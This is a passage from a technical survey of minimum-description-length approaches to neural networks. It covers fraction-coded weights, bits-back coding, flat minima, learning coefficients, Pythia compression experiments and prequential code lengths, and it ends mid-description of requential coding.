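In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) designed a code for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry some values forward from each step to the next. For each unit in the network, the code lists the activation function, the bias if there is one, and the target, type and weight of every outgoing connection. Each activation function has a fixed code length, from 0 bits for a linear unit to 8 for a step function.

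A weight is a signed fraction. One bit gives the sign, and the numerator and denominator follow as whole numbers. To make a whole number decodable, the code writes as many ones as the number has binary digits, then a zero, then the digits. The number 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, so the weight +2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

Most people who want simple weights add a penalty to the training loss instead. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, argue that magnitude is the wrong thing to penalise. Both penalties favour 0.02234 over 0.1, even though 0.02234 takes 57 bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000) and 0.1 takes 13 (1/10).

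A small number can hold a lot of information in its digits. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, cite an old construction that packs a list of bits into one number below 1. Each 0 in the list becomes the base-4 digit 1, and each 1 becomes the digit 3, so the list 1011 becomes 0.3133 in base 4, which is 223/256. However long the list grows, the number stays below 1, so an L1 penalty barely increases, while the fraction code takes 8 more bits for each item. They admit that ordinary training would probably never find such weights. The objection also depends on unlimited precision. If every weight is rounded to the same number of decimal places, an L2 penalty is, up to a constant, the code length under a bell-shaped prior.

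### Networks found by evolution

The length of a fraction changes abruptly as the weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan, Geyer and their co-authors used a genetic algorithm instead. It started from 125,000 random networks and ran for 25,000 generations. At each step it compared two networks by the total length of network and data, and replaced the one with the longer total with a mutated copy of the other. Mutations could change weights and add or remove units and connections.

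The tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the language aⁿbⁿ, each string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, so a network that predicts the next symbol has to count to know when the string ends. After training on 500 strings with n no higher than 22, the evolved network was right about every predictable symbol for the next 1,001 values of n. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks scored 99.8%, but a network that kept predicting b forever would get the same score on strings this long.

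The evolved networks were small enough to check by hand. The one for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit that counts up by one for each a and down by one for each b. Lan and colleagues proved that its predictions are correct for every n, to within one part in a million. Another network learned binary addition from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and provably adds any two numbers. The best standard network got 79.4% of the binary digits in the test sums right.

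With only 100 training strings, however, the network for correctly nested brackets did worse than a standard network on cross-entropy, the average code length per symbol. With two kinds of bracket, which requires remembering the order in which they opened, the search stopped at a total of 148,497 bits. It missed a correct network, built by hand, that scored better on the objective at 147,804 bits. The reported networks were also the ones that did best on the test data. Choosing by training score instead lowered one result, for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, from 100% to 97.6%.

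### A perfect LSTM that training does not find

These comparisons changed the objective, the architecture and the search at once. In the 2024 study, Lan, Chemla and Katzir used only one architecture, a small LSTM, which is a standard recurrent network whose memory cells are controlled by gates. They built one by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ for every n, then trained the same architecture by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, with and without penalties. The best result came from early stopping with no penalty. That network was correct up to n = 72, began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73, and scored 77.3% on lengths up to 1,500.

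The two networks have almost the same training cross-entropy, 0.358, so which one scores lower depends on the rest of the objective. The table gives the lowest score found near each network, with the penalties at their weakest setting.

| Objective | Around the hand-built LSTM | Around the best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
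| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only description length favours the correct network, but the comparison is uneven. The hand-built network needs large weights to hold its gates fully open or shut, and Lan and colleagues set them to 127 rather than 128 because 127 is shorter in their code. The trained network's weights came from gradient descent and were converted to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Nobody looked for shorter fractions that would have worked as well.

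They also report that the hand-built network has the lowest description length in its neighbourhood, which they explored by moving all the weights in random directions. Such moves turn nearly every simple fraction into a long one, so a network with simple weights that gave wrong answers would probably pass the same test.

### Starting from the right answer

Abudy, Well and their co-authors ran a better test. They put a perfect network into the starting population, let the genetic algorithm run under different objectives, and checked where it ended up. Under a suitable objective, the search should stay at the perfect network or move to one at least as good. The table shows how far the final network's cross-entropy on test strings lay above the theoretical optimum. The last column gives the length of the network's own description before and after the search that minimised description length.

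| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty | Bits for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 139 → 139 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 241 → 241 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% | 113 → 113 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% | 579 → 327 |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 967 → 431 |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 870 → 414 |

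The standard penalties move the search away from the perfect network in every task, though L1 does so only negligibly in two of them. The resulting networks overfit, matching the training strings better than the true grammar does. When mutations could change only weights and biases, all the objectives produced networks within 0.2% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but on toy English the gap was 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2, compared with 0.8% for description length.

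Abudy and colleagues conclude that only the description-length objective behaved as it should, but their results support this a little less strongly. In the three tasks where its network kept the same length, the starting network came from an earlier search under the same objective, so the lack of change is unsurprising. The other three starting networks were built by hand, and the objective shortened all of them by over 40%. Two of these got slightly worse, and the one for toy English ended up giving zero probability to a word that the grammar allows. A two-part code should behave this way on 500 strings, because including a rare rule shortens the total description only if the rule saves more bits on the data than it takes to state. The network with the shortest description therefore need not be the perfect one.

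They also started gradient descent from perfect networks in three of the tasks. It drifted away from them with L1, L2 and no penalty, by between 0.1% and 5.0% on the test strings. They could not test description length this way, because it has no gradient. They tried the penalties at only one strength, and every experiment used a single random seed.

### What stands in the way of larger networks

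The lack of a gradient is the main practical obstacle. Each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to produce a network describable in a few hundred bits, while the gradient-descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. Abudy and colleagues hope for faster search methods, or for a smooth substitute that keeps the same preference for simplicity. They expect similar benefits for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but have not tested this.

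The code also suits the tasks. Counting needs weights such as 1 and −1, which are among the fractions that take the fewest bits to encode. A solution that needed a weight of exactly √2 would have no finite description in this code. Lan, Abudy and their colleagues chose fractions, and the code lengths of the activation functions, to match an intuitive idea of simplicity. Whether anything firmer could justify such a choice is a separate question.

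For a network trained in the usual way, this code takes more space than storing the weights uncompressed. A typical weight between 0 and 1, rounded to a fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, takes around 40 bits, compared with 32 for an ordinary floating-point number. Most of those bits specify digits that make little difference to what the network does. Gradient descent does not favour simple fractions, and in the aⁿbⁿ experiment it raised the encoded length of the weights from 274 bits to more than 5,500 while barely changing the predictions.

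## Third view: count only the precision the parameters need

If a weight could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without changing what the network does, a few bits are enough to describe it, however many digits the computer stores. The third view counts only those bits. The Wallace–Freeman formula already does this for a handful of well-behaved parameters, by making the grid cells as wide as the data allow. For a neural network, training must also find weights that tolerate imprecision, and we must decide how many bits to count for weights that can change without any effect.

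### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed training a network whose weights are uncertain. The network draws each weight from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. A wider curve describes the weight less precisely, but it also makes the predictions noisier, which lengthens the code for the data. Training therefore adjusts the means and widths together to minimise the total code length for the weights and the data.

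The bits-back argument shows how to send a vague weight without stating its mean or width. Having to state both would seem to make a vague weight need more bits than an exact one. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the argument to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior density π for the weights, and then proceed as follows.

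1. The sender trains the network on the data and obtains a curve Q, the posterior, for each weight.
2. The sender draws an exact value w from Q, on a very fine grid with spacing t, using a supply of random bits. This uses up −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them.
3. The sender transmits w with the code that belongs to the prior, which takes −log₂ t − log₂ π(w) bits.
4. The sender transmits the data, encoded with the network that has these exact weights.
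5. The receiver decodes the weights and then the data, runs the same training algorithm on the same data, and arrives at the same Q.
6. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 2.

The random bits can come from another compressed file that the sender wanted to transmit anyway. The receiver gets that piece of the file as well, so Hinton and van Camp subtract its length from the bill. The grid spacing cancels, and on average the net length is

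KL(Q, π) + the expected value, under Q, of −log₂ P(D | θ).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, summed over the weights. The second is the expected code length of the data.

If a weight has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a bell-curve posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s, the divergence is log₂(1/s) + (s² + 0.25 − 1)/(2 ln 2) bits. The table splits this divergence into the two steps for a grid spacing of 2^(−20), about one millionth.

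| Standard deviation s | Bits to send the exact value | Random bits recovered | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 |

Ten times the precision takes about 3.3 more bits. A finer grid would raise the two middle columns equally and leave the last one unchanged.

For the thousand coin tosses, with equal prior weight on all biases, the posterior after 700 heads is close to a bell curve of width 0.0145. Its divergence from the prior is 4.1 bits, and the remaining uncertainty about the bias adds 0.7 bits to the cost of encoding the tosses. The total is 4.8 bits above the best fit, which equals the mixture code's total and is a quarter of a bit below what the Wallace–Freeman formula gives. When Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, the net length always equals the mixture code's length, so a message can state the parameters and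 still be as short as one that omits them. Any other Q lengthens the message by its divergence from the exact posterior. Hinton and van Camp's independent bell curves therefore lengthen the message whenever the weights' uncertainties are correlated.

However, the receiver can recover the random bits only after decoding the data and repeating the training. Somebody who wants the network without the data needs the full 21.5 bits for the weight, or another code. So 2.8 bits is the weight's share of a longer message, and a file of that size could not store the weight.

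### A small test and an embarrassment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 molecules and tested it on 420. On a scale where always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1, the network's error was 0.967 without any penalty, 0.317 with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, and 0.286 with the description-length penalty. Linear regression reached 0.291, but its penalty was tuned on the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. The description-length method had the lowest error, but linear regression came close, and one small dataset is weak evidence.

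They got this result by counting only 5% of the weights' description length at first and raising the share in steps. When they counted all of it from the start, training made all the weights equal and set the last bias so that the network always output the mean. Yet this useless network had the shortest total description of all, so a better optimiser would have produced it instead. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights.

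In a large network, each weight can take up fewer bits. The 13 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network can take up at most 0.013 bits each on average if they are to shorten the 166,000-bit message for the labels. Even a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.9, almost as vague as the prior, takes 0.015 bits. When measured, codes of this kind have turned out longer than predictive codes, as described under the fourth view.

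### Flat minima

A year after Hinton and van Camp, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber put the same idea in geometric form in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A minimum of the error is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. At a sharp minimum, the error rises steeply in every direction, so the weights have to be exact. A flat minimum is a large connected region where the error stays about the same, so a rough description of the weights is enough. The longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), argues that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit little.

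To turn flatness into a penalty, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber place a box with edges parallel to the axes around the weights and make it as large as the tolerable error allows. If the box extends a distance Δᵢ from the centre along weight i, they count −Σ log Δᵢ as the bits needed for the weights. Gradient descent minimises the error plus a multiple of this bit count.

In one experiment, they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 points with some wrong labels, where no classifier could achieve an error rate below 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and flat minimum search at most 0.25 points above it. The one hidden unit that survived flat minimum search had an incoming weight of 30 or −30. A penalty on squared weights would have been large here, but the unit works as a switch, and a weight of 28 or 33 would do just as well. They also reported better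 stock market predictions than three rival methods, but with as few as 24 training examples and at most 100 test examples, there is too little data to rely on these results.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber saw it as an advantage that they did not need to choose a good prior. But a box has a length in bits only relative to a larger region that contains it. With a uniform prior over a region of volume V₀ and a uniform posterior over a box of volume V inside it, the bits-back formula gives log₂(V₀/V) bits. Their penalty is this formula without the constant log₂ V₀. It also has a problem with units, because rescaling a network's weights can change the size of the box without changing any output.

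Boxes and independent bell curves also overcount precision when weights can compensate for each other. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. One number would be enough to describe them, since either weight can rise if the other falls by the same amount. But a box with edges along the axes has to be narrow in both directions, so the description length includes two precise numbers.

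### Why many weight settings give one model

Networks have many such trade-offs. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed to deal with them. The theory applies to models with layers or hidden variables, in which different parameters can define the same distribution.

The problem appears even in a network with a single hidden unit, which predicts a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. If the data are 2·tanh(3x) plus noise, only two settings produce the true curve, a = 2 with b = 3 and a = −2 with b = −3. If the data are pure noise around zero, the right prediction is always 0. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 gives that prediction, so the best settings form two crossing lines.

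On the line a = 0, changing b doesn't change any prediction, so no amount of data could determine its value. The Fisher information in the direction of b is therefore zero, which makes the Fisher information matrix singular (its determinant is zero). In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model class regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction, and singular otherwise. Larger networks have far more free directions. For example, whenever a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, all its incoming weights can change without affecting the predictions.

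The Wallace–Freeman formula failed here because it treats the region of good parameters as an ellipsoid, which would be infinitely long in a free direction. Measuring the actual region avoids this problem.

### How the volume of good parameters shrinks

Let the tolerance ε be the rise in loss that we accept, and let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Picking out that region from a larger one of volume V₀ takes log₂(V₀/V(ε)) bits. The table gives this number of bits for four loss functions of two weights, where each weight is between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 1/1000.

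| Loss | Shape of the minimum | Share of the square within tolerance | Bits | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a bowl | 0.079% | 10.3 | 1 |
| w₁² | a valley | 3.2% | 5.0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | two crossing valleys | 14.1% | 2.8 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | two crossing valleys, one with a flatter floor | 32.4% | 1.6 | 1/4 |

In the bowl, both weights have to be right to within about √ε, so the area shrinks in proportion to ε. In the valley only w₁ matters, and the area shrinks like √ε. That halves the number of bits, from about 10 to 5. Watanabe's theory gives the general law. As the tolerance goes to zero,

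V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 2 for the equally steep crossing valleys and 1 in the other three rows. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small tolerance. A regular class with d parameters has λ = d/2, because each parameter has to be right to within about √ε. In a singular class, λ can be much smaller.

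λ also depends on the data. If the true curve is 2·tanh(3x), the one-unit network has λ = 1, as any regular class with two parameters would. If the data are pure noise, its loss behaves like that of the crossing valleys, and λ is 1/2. The prior matters less here than in Wallace's approach. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the volume under a prior density, and any smooth prior that is positive near the minimum changes c but not λ.

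According to *Simple versus short* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, 2λ is the effective number of parameters as long as the only complication is that some parameters are irrelevant, each of which lowers λ by 1/2. This fails for more degenerate minima, such as the last row of the table, where 2λ would be half a parameter. The post describes programs for a universal Turing machine that misreads each symbol with some small probability. If a program still gives the right answer whenever a certain symbol is misread once, the loss rises with the fourth power of that symbol's error probability instead of the square. Such a symbol needs less precision, so a program with built-in error correction can have a smaller λ than a shorter program without it.

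Mathematicians know the exact λ for few networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for networks made only of linear layers, and notes that an earlier upper bound for three-layer networks is far above the known values in some cases. For other networks, researchers estimate λ. Lau and colleagues run noisy gradient descent from the trained weights, with a pull back towards the start. The strength of the noise depends on a number nβ, and the larger nβ is, the closer the weights stay to the minimum. If the volume grows like ε^λ, the loss during this process should be λ/(nβ) above the minimum on average, so multiplying the observed rise by nβ gives an estimate of λ. On linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates matched the known values.

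### A two-part code for singular models

Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, had already proved that λ determines the stochastic complexity of a singular class, the length that codes for the data try to reach. What the theory lacked was a code that states the model. *Simple versus short* warned in 2024 that, until somebody supplied a correct treatment of MDL for singular models, one should not assume that Bayesian simplicity and description length were connected in neural networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, supplied one. They prove that there is a two-part code which, for n independent observations from any distribution in the class, exceeds the code length under the true distribution by

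λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

For a regular class λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives back the familiar half a logarithm per parameter.

The proof builds a grid of models instead of a grid of weights.

1. Choose a finite set of distributions such that every model in the class lies within a divergence of ε from one of them.
2. Give each chosen distribution a probability equal to the share of the parameter space that lands within ε of it. A model that many weight settings can produce gets a short codeword.
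3. State the chosen distribution nearest to the best fit, and encode the data with it. The loss from rounding is about nε, so setting ε to a constant divided by n keeps it bounded. A finer grid would lengthen the first part without shortening the second by more than a constant, and a coarser one would lose more on the data than it saved.
4. Apply the volume law. At ε = a/n, the codeword's length is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.

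The neighbourhoods in step 2 overlap, so the probabilities add up to more than 1 and need rescaling. With a sensibly spaced grid, rescaling adds a bounded number of bits, which the remainder includes. A larger worry is that the remainder, though bounded as n grows, may be enormous for a network with billions of weights. The theorem also assumes that the true distribution belongs to the class and that observations are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language, though they think whole chunks of training text can be treated as independent. Nobody could use the code in practice, because it requires knowing the volume of every neighbourhood.

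### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether ordinary compression is related to λ. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced levels, and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A network that needs more levels is harder to compress. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with R² of at least 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounts for at least 98% of the variation.

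That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The fits leave out some of the plotted checkpoints, and leaving out points that lie off the line would raise R². Urdshals and colleagues also excluded everything after step 90,000, because the original training runs appeared unstable there. Within the remaining range, both quantities mostly rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves of a similar shape. Two quantities that rise together over time will correlate even if neither explains the other. Comparing networks at the same stage of training would be more convincing, but the estimator's settings differ between model sizes, and Urdshals and colleagues trust it mainly for comparing checkpoints of one model.

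The plots also do not show what the derivation predicts. If a grid cell may be as large as the region of good parameters, the critical number of levels N satisfies

log₂ N ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

The number of levels should therefore grow exponentially with λ, but the text and captions describe a straight line and call it expected. An exponential looks straight over a narrow range, so the plots don't contradict the theory, but they test it only weakly.

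A bigger problem is that the effect the formula predicts is too small. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and for a model with 14 million parameters, a λ of 500 would mean 0.00004 bits per weight. A change of that size could not show up as a different number of levels. Even the largest possible λ, d/2, would give only half a bit. The later checkpoints must therefore need more levels mostly because of the constant that the formula leaves out, or because of errors in the estimates.

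Comparing volumes is a shortcut that ignores the shape of the good region. In the valley from the table, that region is a strip 2 long and 0.063 wide. A square of equal area would have sides of 0.36 and stick far out of the strip. A quantiser with the same spacing for every weight must therefore match its cells to the strip's width, and it uses 10 bits where 5 would be enough. The theorem guarantees that a short code exists, but rounding each weight separately may produce a much longer one.

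Other compression methods gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues set the range of levels by the largest weight instead of choosing it to minimise the loss, the lines fitted worse. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly got harder as λ rose, except late in the training of the largest model. Deleting attention heads, components that let a transformer draw on earlier words, produced curves too jagged to compare with λ. The experiments support the modest claim that as a Pythia model trains, its estimated λ tends to rise and it tends to become harder to compress.

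### How many bits is that?

Urdshals and colleagues list their values for large networks as unrealistic. With a trillion observations, λ = 500 gives a leading term of about 20,000 bits, so a language model would fit into 2.5 kilobytes plus the unknown constant. The estimator's settings may be part of the reason. The researchers found the value of β that theory recommends too small for stable estimates, so they set nβ to 30. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means the wandering network's loss averaged 3.3 above the trained network's. That is nearly seven times the tolerance in the quantisation test, while λ describes what happens as the tolerance goes to zero.

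Measuring the volume directly gives a very different answer. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) moved away from the trained weights in random directions until the network's predictions diverged from the original ones by 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They used these distances to estimate the probability that a random initialisation lands in the region within them. That probability is about one in 10^(360 million) for the 31-million-parameter Pythia model. By the bits-back argument, describing the network then takes about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than storing the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Either the true volume is much larger, which Scherlis and Belrose consider possible because their method tends to underestimate it, or the initialisation distribution is a poor prior for trained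 weights.

Their estimates do behave like a measure of complexity in other ways. The volume shrank as Pythia trained, and an image classifier that they had trained to do badly on some held-out images ended up with a smaller volume than a normal one. But the volume was proportional to the tolerance raised to half the number of parameters, as in a regular model. At that rate, halving the tolerance would take about 15 million more bits for the small Pythia model, while the estimates of λ imply only a few hundred.

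Scherlis and Belrose suggest two reasons for the gap. They required the predictions to stay the same, which is stricter than keeping the loss low because a network can change many of its predictions while its average loss stays the same. Their bell-shaped prior also limits how far the weights can move in directions that would otherwise be free. Both reasons would make the disagreement partly a matter of definition. They also propose a slower sampling method that would measure the volume itself and could show how far off their estimate is.

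## Fourth view: describe the training that produced the parameters

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a small Pythia model takes more bits to describe than its file contains. Yet anyone who reruns its training exactly gets the same file. On the fourth view, we should therefore describe the weights by describing the training that produced them. A weight then takes no more bits at full precision than it would rounded, because the receiver computes its digits instead of reading them from the message.

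### Sending a network by sending its labels

The prequential code is the standard way to send such a recipe. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the approach in 1984, and "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". For a set of labelled images, the code works as follows.

1. The sender and receiver both have the images. They agree on an architecture, initial weights, a training procedure with a stopping rule, and a random seed.
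2. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model, at log₂ 10 bits each if there are ten classes.
3. Both of them train the network on the labels sent so far, and end up with identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with this network.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has all the labels, then train once more on the whole set.

For a coin, the training can be as simple as predicting heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t tosses. For the thousand tosses with 700 heads, the product of these predictions is exactly the probability given by the mixture code with equal weights on all biases, so the message is 4.8 bits longer than it would be with the best-fitting bias. Prequential, two-part and mixture codes have the same length up to a bounded term under strong assumptions, including that the observations are independent and come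 from a model in the class, and that the data can identify the parameters. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of these assumptions. In 2018 they measured how much the code lengths differ in practice on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

| Code for the labels | MNIST, kbit | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
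| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The lengths marked "over" cover the weights but not the labels. In the subspace row, training could move the weights only within a random subspace. For CIFAR-10 this subspace had 2,900 dimensions, so the sender transmits 2,900 numbers at 32 bits each. The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's scheme with noisy weights and recovered random bits.

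The variational code was about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and more than five times as long on MNIST. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimises the variational code length, while nobody optimised the prequential code. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also small and inaccurate. Training may have failed to find the best bell curves, or independent bell curves may match the true posterior poorly. Even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior is the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

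The prequential code is inefficient at the start, because a large network trained on a few hundred labels overfits and can predict the next block worse than uniform guessing does. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 labels, but its total code length didn't fall below that of uniform guessing until about 5,000. Letting the code switch between networks, or between copies of one network that stopped training at different times, shortens the code further. The length depends on the training method as well as the architecture, and the same kind of network had a longer code without data augmentation and batch normalisation, two common aids to training.

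### Which bits describe the weights?

The prequential message encodes only labels, but the receiver also ends up with a trained network. The 45,300 bits are therefore enough to specify both the 50,000 labels and the weights, and the message has no separate part for each.

Researchers usually split the total by subtracting the bits that the labels would take if the receiver already had the final network. Blier and Ollivier interpret the remainder as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. Yang and colleagues call this remainder the prequential regret. If the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, there is almost nothing to subtract, and nearly the whole message counts as a description of the network.

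For a language model that sees each piece of text once, the same estimate can be read off the loss curve. Plot the loss per token against the number of tokens seen. The area under the curve is the prequential code length. The rectangle under the final loss is roughly what the same text would take with the finished model, and the area between the curve and the rectangle is the estimate for the model. Suppose that the loss after t tokens is E + (t/t₀)^(−β), where E is a floor that no amount of training removes and β is between 0 and 1. After D tokens, the area above the final loss is

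β/(1 − β) · t₀^β · D^(1−β).

With β = ½, four times as much text doubles the estimate. The estimate doesn't depend on the floor E, so unpredictable text doesn't make the model look more complex.

This is convenient, but it isn't a valid description length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain where the argument breaks down. For Kolmogorov complexity K, up to small terms,

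K(weights) = K(data and weights) − K(data, given the weights).

The prequential length is an upper bound on the first quantity on the right, and the code length under the final model is an upper bound on the second, so their difference can be too high or too low. For example, if the true values are 100 and 90 bits, the weights take 10 bits. Measured values of 120 and 90 would give 30 bits, while 105 and 104 would give 1.

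The estimate can be badly wrong even in a simple case. Suppose a network makes a single pass over 50,000 random labels. It can't learn to predict them, so the loss stays at log₂ 10 and the area above the final loss is zero. But each label changes the weights, and a different labelling would almost certainly have produced different weights. Given the exact weights and enough computing time, one could therefore recover the labels by trying every labelling. This means K(data, given the weights) is close to zero, but the estimate uses 166,000 bits in its place. The exact weights take about 166,000 bits to specify. An estimate of zero may still be what we want, because those bits are useless for prediction, but it then measures what the network has learned rather than how many bits it takes to send its weights.

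### A theorem about the regret

Yang and colleagues set out to prove that the regret does bound a description length of the weights. Fix the inputs X, draw the labels Y from their true distribution P, and train a network. Repeating this many times gives a distribution T over trained weights θ, and T determines a code in which θ takes −log₂ T(θ | X) bits. Let Q_θ be the trained network's predictions. The theorem requires that, for every outcome,

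Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

On the left is the probability that the trained network gives to its training labels. On the right is the probability that somebody would give to those labels after seeing only the inputs and the finished weights, and working backwards through the training. If the condition holds, then

expected regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + KL(P, Q_preq),

where H is entropy, the average code length under the best code, and the last term is the divergence from the true label distribution to the prequential code's predictions. If training is deterministic, inputs and labels fix the weights, so H(θ | X, Y) is zero. The expected regret is then at least H(θ | X), the average description length of the weights under T. If training is random, the subtracted term is the randomness that a receiver could recover by the bits-back argument.

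With deterministic training, the weights are a function of the inputs and labels, so the length of the description in the theorem, H(θ | X), cannot exceed H(Y | X), the entropy of the labels given the inputs. This entropy is tiny for a clean dataset. It would be zero if every image had exactly one possible label, and about 5,600 bits for the whole CIFAR-10 training set if one label in a hundred were wrong at random, far below the 45,300 bits of the prequential code.

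This is because T already contains the true relation between images and labels. A receiver who knows that relation can label the images, train the network and get almost the right weights without any message. The message only has to convey the random variation in the labels, so the code leaves out the structure that a network has to learn from its data. That structure appears in the theorem's last term, as the extra length of the prequential code compared with a code that uses the true relation.

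The condition is also much stronger than it looks. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many labellings lead to the same weights. These requirements conflict, because a network can't give a probability above one half to two different labellings of the same images. More generally, for fixed weights, each side of the inequality is a probability distribution over labellings and sums to 1, so the left side can't be larger for one labelling without being smaller for another. The condition can therefore hold for every outcome only if the two sides are equal, and nothing in ordinary training makes them equal.

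A weaker result holds without this condition. When training is deterministic, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so no code for the labels can be shorter on average than H(θ | X). The expected regret is therefore at least H(θ | X) minus the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with the final network, which is small if the network fits them well. This argument applies to any code for the labels, even one that uses no model, so it doesn't rely on any special property of the prequential code.

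Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition fails for networks that underfit or strongly memorise, and that nobody can check it directly for a real network. Three of their 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, even had negative regret. All three had a strong penalty on large weights and got less than a quarter of their training labels right. The theorem doesn't settle whether the regret nonetheless predicts errors on new data, which has to be tested empirically.

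### Requential coding

An actual code for the model must leave out the bits that encode the data. Qiu and colleagues identify two kinds of waste in the prequential code. It transmits one particular dataset, although another sample from the same source would have trained the network just as well. Its length also includes, at every step, the whole gap between the network and the truth, although a training step closes only a small part of that gap.

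Their requential code removes both. It uses a student model, which the receiver ends up with, and a teacher model, which only the sender has. The teacher usually has the same architecture as the student and trains on real data.

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student, the same training rule and the same random seed.
2. The student and the seed together define a numbered list of candidate batches of training data, all drawn from the student's own predictions.
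3. The sender picks one candidate, by a rule under which the chosen batch has the same distribution as a batch drawn from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
5. The receiver regenerates that one batch. Both of them train their copy of the student on it, and return to step 2.

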